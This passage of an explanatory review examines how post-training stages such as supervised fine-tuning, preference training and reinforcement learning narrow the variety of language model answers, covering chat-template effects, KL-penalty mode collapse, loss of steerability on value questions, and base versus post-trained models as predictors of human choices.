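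Sampling a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer helps less when its answers vary less. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, because 16 nearly identical answers provide little more information than one. All 13 models solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so post-training mostly made correct answers more frequent and did little to extend the range of problems the model could solve.

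### Better stories that resemble one another

Story quality can't be checked automatically, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's. It preferred Think's stories in 97.3% of comparisons, and Instruct's at the same rate. For both models, the Vendi Score fell from the base model's 6.9 distinct stories out of 16 to 2.6. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories were preferred in only about half of comparisons.

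Comparing two stories at a time does not show whether a model has already written much the same story 15 times. Think is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story, but a teacher whose whole class gives it the same prompt may get many similar ones. The base model is also easy to beat, since it has not been trained to answer requests, and a language model's judgments of fiction may not match people's.

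Most of the rise in win rate and most of the loss of variety came with supervised fine-tuning. Right after that stage, Think had a win rate of 96.8% and had already lost 56% of the base model's variety. Training on this set of examples made the model's stories both better and more uniform, but this doesn't show that good stories must be alike.

### How far the data explain the difference

Instruct's 38% loss at supervised fine-tuning is measured against the base model, but Instruct was trained from the Think fine-tune, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning on the Instruct examples partly restored the lost variety, raising the share kept to 62%. The recovery was large for news summaries and for questions about common misconceptions, but variety fell further on IFEval and WildBench. Preference training then lowered the overall share to 39%, and reinforcement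 learning lowered it to 34%.

This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce the variety of a model's answers, but weaker evidence for the researchers' advice to collect examples from more models. Instruct's examples came from three models, all made by OpenAI, while Think's came from two models made by different companies. The Instruct examples also left out written reasoning and added function calls, which let a model use other software. A direct test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from one model and once with answers from many.

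The researchers say Think lost little variety during preference training because it had little left to lose. But it lost a smaller share of its remaining variety too, about 11% compared with 37% for Instruct. Differences between the two models' preference pairs may also have contributed.

Using a temperature of 0.6 for every model is unlikely to have caused the loss of variety. The base model's answers were less varied at the study's settings (mean embedding distance 0.323) than at its recommended settings (0.368), so the choice made the later loss look smaller. This check covered only the base model, though, and the sizes of the losses might change if every model ran at a higher temperature.

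Results from one model family at one size may not hold for others. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measured answer variety in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, at a temperature of 1.0. They gave a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt, one after another, and calculated how hard the last answer was to predict from the others. Their score also penalizes incoherent text. On everyday requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

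*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied the same OLMo 2 model but found that preference training had a much stronger effect than supervised fine-tuning. It used MAUVE and Recall, which compare a whole collection of generated texts with a reference collection. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect in either study. Which stage appears responsible can therefore depend on the measure used.

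### Earlier explanations that blamed RLHF

Before these comparisons, many researchers blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarize an influential 2023 experiment in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in following instructions. That experiment compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so it could not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* then separated the stages and measured diversity both in single-token predictions and in whole answers. Supervised and reward-based training affected these two kinds of diversity differently.

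Olmo 3's main losses of variety came without a reward model trained on people's comparisons, so such a loss does not require RLHF in that sense. Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause one either. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys, then compared how often two answers match among people and in a model's output. The probability of a match is C = Σ p², where p is the share of each answer. For example, if people divide 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers, their C is 0.38. A model that divides its answers 80%, 10% and 10% has a C of 0.66. The model's C divided by the people's is 1.74, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model varied as much as people do.

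Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the best possible model would. A model with a KL near zero must therefore vary its answers about as much as people do.

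Small datasets can have the opposite effect. The fourth model started close to the human level, but early in training its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. One explanation, from *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that models overfit to the dominant patterns in small, curated datasets and neglect rare answers.

Adding training data does not make a model's answers more varied if the data are narrow. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that adding instruction examples made stories less varied. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training examples. Think's 2.3 million examples may have narrowed its answers so much because the answers of two language models differ much less than those of thousands of survey respondents.

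### Two training remedies

The annotation paper proposes to keep the base model's range of subjects while changing how it writes about them. It treats an answer as the result of two steps, a choice of content z and then a text y that expresses it:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, R is the distribution of content and Q is the distribution of texts with that content. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. The proposed method puts a short annotation before each pretraining document, listing things like its topic and the people in it, so that the model learns to write an annotation before a text. The post-training examples also have annotations, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It learns to answer well given an annotation, and its choice of annotations should stay close to what it learned in pretraining. When it answers a user, it writes an annotation, then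 a reply that matches it.

In the best case, this method caused one-sixth as much diversity loss as ordinary fine-tuning. On a test of stories beginning "Once upon a time", a model with 2.5 billion weights closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. The paper also found that the gap between base and post-trained models widens with size in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, so tests on much larger models would be valuable. The main drawback is that developers have to add the annotations during pretraining, so they cannot apply the method to a finished model.

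*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method for existing models called MoDA, or mode-conditioned diversity alignment. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt six times, with a different system prompt each time that gives it only a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for differing from the closest of the other five:

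d = min (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the embeddings of two answers. Taking the minimum means that an answer earns little if it has even one near-copy in the group. An answer gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model, which stops the model from earning diversity rewards with nonsense. There are also penalties for excessive length and for switching languages.

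The experiments used Qwen3-8B. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the MoDA model gave 40. On tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, the MoDA model reached a mean embedding distance of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, a form of preference training that favours good but unusual answers. The MoDA model's average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's.

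Some of the gain in diversity may come from the role lines, since changing the system prompt can change an answer without any training. Comparing MoDA with the original model under the same numbered roles would isolate the effect of training. MoDA's reward also directly encourages something close to embedding distance, although the model scored higher on the Vendi Score as well. MoDA is designed to return to its standard behaviour without a role line, so a user who asks for a shade of blue in an ordinary chat would probably still get one of the usual shades.

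## The effect of the chat template on variety

Post-trained models normally receive their input inside a chat template, so any measurement of their variety may partly reflect the template. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by removing the template. They asked for a random news item 1,024 times. Nearly all the headlines were about science with the full template, but they covered sports, health, politics and other subjects with the instruction alone. The template seems to reduce variety, but the study probably overstates the effect, because a model given only the instruction doesn't always follow it.

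### Four formats

Yun and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same instruction:

| Format | What surrounds the instruction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full template | The model's usual markers and any default system prompt | Nothing |
| Fake template | Invented markers in a similar layout | The markers used in training |
| Plain labels | "user:" before it and "assistant:" after it | All markers and any system prompt |
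| Bare instruction | Nothing | The role labels as well |

They tried all four on three models and three tasks. The fake template increased variety only modestly, plain labels increased it more, and the bare instruction increased it the most. The exact markers therefore seem to matter less than the signal that an assistant's reply comes next.

For Qwen, the first two formats also contained the default "helpful assistant" system prompt, so removing the markers removed that prompt too. The other models' templates had no system prompt in this study, so losing a system prompt can't explain their results.

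### Nine tasks and five models

The researchers mainly compared the full template with the bare instruction. In six of the nine tasks, models answered questions, wrote sentences from given words or continued stories. For each of 512 prompts, the researchers took ten answers and measured the mean embedding distance between them. In the other three tasks, models produced 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations, and GPT-4o extracted one label from each, such as its topic or title.

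These are the embedding distances for ROCStory, a set of short stories to continue, and CommonGen, which asks for a sentence using words such as "hay", "eat" and "horse":

| Model | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare | CommonGen, template | CommonGen, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
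| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Llama on CommonGen, Tulu on travel, and Qwen on news and books. The differences on CommonGen were small, which makes sense because the required words limit what a sentence can be about in either format.

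Other ways of increasing variety worked less well. Raising the temperature helped less with the template than without it. Telling a smaller Llama model to be creative while keeping the template raised its distance on ROCStory only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction.

### Entropy scores above 1

For news, travel and books, Yun and colleagues say they used normalized entropy:

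D = −Σ p ln p / ln n

where p is the share of each label and n is the number of different labels. This score can't exceed 1, which it reaches when all labels are equally common. Yet the published scores for travel and books run from 1.02 to 4.83.

The researchers may have left out the division for these two tasks. If they also used natural logarithms, Llama's book scores of 1.49 with the template and 4.03 without it would correspond to about 4 and 56 equally common titles. The news scores, which range from 0.05 to 0.22, seem too low. An even split between five topics would score 1 with the division and 1.6 without it, so the news scores are hard to reconcile with headlines spread over many subjects.

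The sizes of these differences are therefore unreliable. Even their direction could depend on whether the researchers divided by ln n, because n can differ between formats. The embedding distances don't have this problem, and they favour the bare instruction in 29 of 30 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions come from the entropy scores.

### A narrower start

Yun and colleagues also measured the entropy of the next token over the first 50 tokens of answers to 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, and they suggest that the template restricts a model to a narrow range of answers early on.

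Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used entropy to calculate the effective number of plausible next tokens. Post-trained models had two to five times fewer than base models overall, and up to ten times fewer at the start of an answer, where the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. A nearly fixed opening restricts the rest of the answer. When the researchers gave a base model an assistant-style opening such as "Sure", its continuations narrowed in a similar way. But they always used the chat template with post-trained models, so they could not separate the template's effect from that of training.

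A model may have chosen a subject before it produces the first token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used open requests such as "Think of a food" and found that a post-trained model's choice of topic was much more concentrated than its base model's.

High entropy after a bare instruction is harder to interpret, because it may reflect many possible news stories or uncertainty about whether a news story comes next.

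### The cost in accuracy and quality

To find out what the template contributes to performance, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on a standard set of instruction examples. They trained one version with the template and tested it both with and without it. They trained another on plain instructions and tested it in that format. These are the percentages of correct answers:

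| Test | Base model | Trained and tested with template | Same model, template removed | Trained and tested without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 26 | 39 | 24 | 44 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18 | 31 | 16 | 31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54 | 49 | 49 | 51 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 82 | 74 | 79 | 77 |

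Yun and colleagues conclude that using the same format in training and testing matters for GSM8K and IFEval but makes little difference to knowledge questions. The second conclusion holds for MMLU, but removing the template more than doubled the score on WebQuestions and nearly doubled it on HumanEval.

The chat template's advantage in maths doesn't always hold either. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions, each with one worked example, and the template lowered accuracy in all six.

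The quality of ordinary answers also differed between formats. Yun and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 805 requests and had a reward model pick the best. The template gave better results than the bare instruction, no matter how many answers the reward model could choose from. Picking the best of many should help most when the answers are varied, but even here the bare instruction's extra variety did not make up for its lower quality. The model trained on plain instructions did better than either, so good answers don't require special markers.

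### A freer model or a different task

Removing the template seems to partly undo the effect of fine-tuning. On five of the six tests in the table, the template-trained model without its template scored closer to the base model than to its own result with the template. A base model might continue "Please write a news about a random topic." with a headline, another instruction, or a note about length.

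In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave newer open models vague openings such as "Let's think step by step." When the opening was inside a chat template, the models often asked what the user wanted to think about. Without the template, they continued the text, producing output that included programming problems, fiction and exam questions. In 6.8% of the outputs without a template, the model got stuck repeating a phrase.

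A few off-task answers can greatly increase the measured variety. Suppose ten stories are all at a distance of 0.19 from one another, which is Llama's ROCStory score with the template. If two of them are replaced by unrelated texts at a distance of 0.7 from everything else, 28 of the 45 pairs stay at 0.19 and 17 rise to 0.7. The mean rises to 0.38, Llama's score without the template, although the other eight stories are no more varied than before. Yun and colleagues did not report how many answers were off task, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from such answers.

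The model trained on plain instructions partly tests whether the extra variety comes from a mismatch with the training format, because a bare instruction was its normal input. Averaged over the six tasks with embedding distances, it scored 0.51, while the template-trained model scored 0.42 with its template and 0.52 without it. By this average, almost all the extra variety remained when the format matched the training. On ROCStory, however, the plain-instruction model scored only 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the template-trained model with its template and 0.47 without it. Most of the gain on short stories therefore appeared only when the format did not match the training, which would be expected if the template-trained model was sometimes doing a different task without its template.

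### Format and weights

Karouzos and colleagues appear to contradict these findings, but they did not test removing the chat template. They concluded that the loss of variety in Olmo 3 lies in the weights and not in the output format. They used "format" to mean the reasoning that the Think version writes before it answers. When they suppressed this reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, variety hardly recovered. The largest gains they mention were 0.046 for stories, about a seventh of what Think had lost, and 0.025 for IFEval, about a sixth.

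The two studies are therefore compatible. Karouzos and colleagues showed that one change made while the model is in use (at inference) does not restore variety. Their broader claim that no change at inference can restore variety by itself goes beyond what their experiment showed.

*Mind the Gap* comes closest to separating the effect of the chat template from that of the weights. It compared base models completing plain text, post-trained models completing plain text, and post-trained models given a chat template. The test used five pairs of models, with 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts. To make sure every model wrote a story, the researchers supplied the first 20 tokens of a human-written one.

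Post-trained models wrote less varied stories than base models even without the template (p < 0.001). The template reduced variety further (p < 0.01), except on one measure of wording for Llama 3.1 8B. The template's effect is therefore not just a result of models failing to write stories. Stories written with the template also scored lower on quality, unlike the answers in Yun and colleagues' test, but quality here meant resemblance to human stories.

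The comparison is imperfect because the 50 human openings differed, which added variety in every condition, and because the prompt wording was "Write a story" in the template version but "The story is as follows" in the plain version. It is still better evidence than the bare-instruction tests, because all the models were writing the same kind of text.

Chat markers have an effect because post-training has taught the model what to do after them. The loss of variety can therefore be in the weights and still depend partly on the template, so it is slightly misleading to ask whether the format or the weights cause it. A fuller test would give each Olmo 3 checkpoint the same story openings with and without the template, to show at which stage of training the template starts to make a difference.

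### Tests on newer models

Kwon and Zou repeated part of the experiment on 14 open models, asking each one 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the chat template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Kwon and Zou plotted the answers but did not report a diversity score, so their results support the direction of Yun and colleagues' finding but not its size.

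Outsiders can't run the same test on models they reach only through a company's chat interface, because the company's software adds the template, but they can change the format of the reply. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) compares answers in ordinary chat with answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% of the time in JSON. When asked for a colour 20 times in each format, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in chat but always did in JSON.

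Over all 31 questions, different models' answers became more alike when written in JSON or XML, which models often learn to use in post-training. Two other data formats had no reliable effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made the answers less alike. Parikh takes this as evidence that much of the effect comes from training. But each model's own answers stayed about as varied as before, so JSON mostly changed which answer a model preferred, whereas removing the chat template changed how varied its answers were.

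## Fine-tuning towards one side of a value disagreement

Olmo 3 lost variety in its answers to prompts that did not specify a view. A narrow default matters less if users can get other views by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether post-training can also stop models from giving other views on request. They fine-tuned models towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as personal choice against loyalty to one's group, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models almost completely stopped answering from that side in multiple-choice tests, but the loss was much smaller when they answered in their own words.

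### Default collapse and steerability loss

Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean that a model almost always answers neutral prompts from one perspective, and "steerability loss" to mean that explicit instructions to adopt a perspective have become less effective. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had already described steerable models, which faithfully fit their answers to a given value, framework or population.

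A model can have either problem without the other. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat until a user mentions being vegan has a narrow default but is fully steerable. A set of survey questions about religion showed the opposite case. Before any one-sided training, the model's answers split 52% to 48% between the majority positions of atheists and Protestants, but it could take both sides on request for only 42% of the questions.

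### How training enlarges a small difference in reward

Without any restraint, reinforcement learning would push a model towards giving only its highest-scoring answer. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the training aims to maximise

average reward − (1/β) · KL

Here the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. For any prompt, the probabilities that maximise this quantity are

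π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. DPO aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. At β = 5, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%. At β = 25, it becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely, and its probability rises to over 99%.

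Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. Under that assumption, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a very slight majority, 55% to 45%. In this example, a β of 1 would reproduce that split, while a β of 25 would almost eliminate the minority's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and shows that it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

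The starting probabilities matter too. If the better answer starts at 10%, it reaches only 23% at β = 5, but 94% at β = 25. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 11.

### When collapse is the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that losing diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If so, better algorithms or more computing power would not prevent it. Their argument applies under two common conditions.

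One is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. At a β of 1,000, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another when the two started out equally likely.

The other condition is that good answers have equal rewards but very different starting probabilities. This is typical of verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. The factor exp(βr) is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative probabilities don't change, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The formula predicts that the original preference will persist but not grow, so unless it was already overwhelming, something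 else in training must have strengthened it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because an answer's probability can never reach exactly zero if it starts above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would never appear in practice.

Changing the rewards can avoid the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that start out rare just enough to cancel their disadvantage. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended requests, a model trained this way gave up to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with about 3.9 after ordinary training, though diversity measured by embedding distance did not improve. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes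 dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that answers appear in proportion to their rewards. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would lead to shares of 56% and 44%.

### Twelve copies of each model

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent the opposite ends, or poles, of one of six cultural dimensions taken from the work of Geert Hofstede:

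| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, questioning authority | Deference to leaders |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Structure and predictability |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Time orientation | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
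| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment |

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole, making twelve copies for every setting. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its fine-tuning came on top of earlier post-training. To test whether the effects would spread to new topics, they excluded all questions about work and family from training, along with a third of the questions on the other five topics.

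They then tested the copies with two kinds of prompt. The neutral prompt told the model to answer from the perspective it would normally take. The steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. The researchers showed the two options in both orders and averaged the probabilities of the answer letters. A question counted as steerable only if the model favoured the answer that the instruction called for under both opposing instructions. A model whose answers didn't change with the instructions would score 0%, and one that answered at random would score about 25%.

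### An early shift in the default, then a loss of steerability

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' default within a small fraction of the first pass through the training questions. By then, they chose the answer for the side they were trained towards on nearly all the held-out questions. By the end of training, Llama's copies did so on 99% to 100% of them, even for work and family.

Steerability also fell quickly. Llama could answer 88% of the questions from either side before training, but only 27% after 48 single-question updates. Steerability was 0.9% at the end of the full run, which had between 1,314 and 1,524 updates. When steering failed, the copies gave the answer of the side they had been trained on, whichever side the prompt specified.

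The researchers also removed the answer options and had the models explain their views in a few sentences. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, rated these replies from 1 to 7, where 7 is full agreement with a given pole and 4 is neutral. Llama's default rating moved towards the trained pole, from 4.00 to 5.54 after 48 updates and to 6.09 by the end, although the fine-tuning contained only multiple-choice questions.

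Steerability fell much less in these replies. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before training, and its trained copies scored 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end. The same copies had almost no steerability in the multiple-choice test, so the 0.9% figure greatly overstates how much of the opposing view they had lost.

The DPO results show most clearly that default collapse and steerability loss are separate. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer could therefore use a stronger penalty to get nearly the same default with much less loss of steerability.

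With RLHF, the researchers also varied how much the simulated annotators disagreed. When the annotators were unanimous, Llama's copies chose the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 5, 90% at β = 50 and 92% at β = 1,000. Reversing the preferences on a quarter of the training questions barely changed the result at β = 1,000 (93%), because the reward models had learned to give the majority's answer a higher reward on most questions. With a split of 55 to 45, the reward gaps were tiny and the copies chose the trained pole on 70% of questions.

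The strength of the penalty did not explain how RLHF affected steerability in free-form replies. The average score for following instructions fell during training, ending at 5.38 with β = 1,000 and 4.31 with β = 10. If a weaker penalty caused the loss, one would expect the opposite. This may be because the penalty covered only the balance between the two answer options, so it did not stop the rest of the model's output from changing. At β = 10, the two answer letters together had only 13% of the probability, down from over 90% before training.

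Low probability on the letters makes the multiple-choice results for RLHF less reliable, but it does not explain the collapse in steerability under supervised fine-tuning. In six of Llama's twelve fine-tuned copies, the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, and steerability was still no higher than 0.9%. The researchers trained each copy only once, but all twelve showed the same pattern.

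### Whether the model cannot tell or will not answer

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. To distinguish between these explanations, Dierking and colleagues gave the models a recognition test, in which the prompt described one pole, asked which of the two options matched it, and added a reminder that the question was not about the model's own preference. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both poles correctly.

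The researchers then trained the collapsed copies of Llama only on recognition questions about both poles. They also repeated the whole procedure with 719 political questions from Pew surveys, on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans take opposite sides. The table gives averages on held-out questions. The default starts at 50% because one copy was trained towards each pole in every pair.

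| Questions | Stage | Trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval | Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| CDEval | After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| CDEval | After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Pew politics | Before training | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| Pew politics | After one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| Pew politics | After recognition training | 90% | 66% | 64% |

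On CDEval, recognition and steerability fell together, and the model also failed at recognition on most of the questions where steering failed. Dierking and colleagues conclude that steering fails more often because the model can't comply than because it won't, though they do not claim that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steerability.

Their other results make "can't" less convincing. Copies that failed the recognition test could still argue for the opposing view in their own words, so they must still have understood it to some extent. On the political questions, recognition rose during one-sided training while steerability fell. Even before training, Llama could be steered on more CDEval questions than it recognised. A simpler explanation is that the copies had learned to pick one kind of answer whenever they were given two such options, whatever the prompt asked. This habit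 would severely lower both multiple-choice scores but affect free-form replies less.

Recognition training worked whichever explanation is correct. It restored steerability on CDEval to at least 77% in every copy, and ten of the twelve copies kept the trained default on at least 92% of questions. The copy trained towards competition and status kept it on 74%, and the one trained towards past and present commitments kept it on 35%. Free-form replies also improved, with the average score for following instructions rising to 6.63, above the original 6.28.

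Some of this improvement may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Another drawback was that about 13% of the free-form replies were unusable after the repair. In the copy trained towards care and quality of life, only 21% were valid.

### What carries over to commercial models

Dierking and colleagues trained these copies only on one side of one disagreement. They did not set out to describe commercial models, whose post-training combines many goals and includes a lot of practice in following instructions. Because recognition training succeeded, there is reason to expect less damage when the training data also include tasks that require a model to consider both sides.

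Released models show a milder loss of a related kind. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared post-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their base models. The models received a task description and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and had to predict the next answer. The post-trained models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On tests of general ability, they were more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two. The loss therefore seems specific to tasks in which a model must adapt to new information about what someone would say. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot show whether one-sided training data caused the loss.

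A model can also respond strongly to an instruction without representing the intended group well. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how much closer an instruction brings a model to real people's answers:

Δ = D(default, group) − D(steered, group)

where D is the distance between two distributions of answers. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model expresses support 30% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of that group. If D is the difference in percentage points, Δ is 30 − 35, or −5. The instruction moved the model by 65 points but left it further from the group than before. CDEval cannot reveal this kind of error, because its poles are written principles and do not come with a record of how any group answered.

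### Matching a prescribed mix of views

Recognition training restores the ability to express other views on request but mostly leaves the narrow default in place. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the training goal:

average reward − (1/β) · KL(model, start) − (1/η) · KL(views, target)

The developer chooses a target share of answers for each view. The second penalty grows as the model's actual mix of views moves away from this target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. The researchers proved that, in the ideal solution, the penalty changes how often each view appears but leaves the relative probabilities of answers that express the same view as ordinary reward training would have made them.

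In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.2, ordinary training at β = 25 gave a split of over 99% to under 1%. With a target of 50% for each view and η = 1, the split would be about 55% to 45%, however large β became. A big enough reward gap could still make one view rare, but increasing β alone could not make it disappear.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen disagreement and to rate each answer from 1 to 7. An answer gains reward if its rating is less common than the target requires and loses reward if its rating is more common. The method pools ratings across prompts because estimating the mix for each prompt would take many more samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on others, so someone who asked the same question repeatedly might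 get only one view.

The researchers tried the method twice on a version of Llama 3 8B. In one run, they rewarded answers favouring competition and status while setting a target for answers about authority. The model's default probability of favouring competition and status rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence between its answers about authority and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, they rewarded answers favouring indulgence and set a target for individualism. The default probability of favouring indulgence rose from 82% to 91%, and the KL divergence from the individualism target fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions about individualism also concerned indulgence, so the two goals partly conflicted.

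The results are promising but preliminary. The researchers compared each trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained on the reward alone, so it is unclear how much the second penalty contributed. They also did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

Both targets set the share of neutral answers to zero, so the second run got closer to its target partly by cutting that share from 24% to 14%. A developer who thinks a balanced reply is often best would need a different target. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes its targets from data on people's values, with a separate distribution for every question, but a developer using this approach still has to decide whose values to count.

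## Base and post-trained models as predictors of human behaviour

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people in experiments and surveys, where a model should give the answers people give, including their mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that base models predict people's choices better than post-trained models do. The difference is small but appears in nearly all the paper's comparisons. Other studies have found conditions in which post-trained models predict better.

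### Psych-201 and its score

Psych-201 is a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in plain text, from the instructions to the last response. In one experiment, people saw compound words and pressed E if the word existed in English or R if it did not. One transcript includes these trials:

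| Word | Key pressed | Correct key |
|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | R | R |
| bunkpunk | R | R |
| seaplane | R | E |
| bloodshed | E | E |
| westscheme | R | R |

This person got "seaplane" wrong, so a model that always expected the correct answer would have failed to predict that response.

The researchers gave each model the transcript and recorded the probability, p, that it assigned to each response the person made. The score is the average negative log-likelihood over all N responses:

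NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Lower scores are better. Suppose one model gives the correct key a probability of 95% on every trial, and another gives it 80%. Both guess four of these five responses correctly. The 95% model scores 0.05 on each of those four but 3.00 on "seaplane", for an average of 0.64. The 80% model scores 0.22 on each of the four and 1.61 on "seaplane", for an average of 0.50. The 80% model does better because its confidence matches how often this person was right.

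The best model in the study, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, had an average score of 1.557, equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%. Some experiments allow many possible responses, such as any word that comes to mind, so 21% is better than it may sound.

### A small disadvantage in a consistent direction

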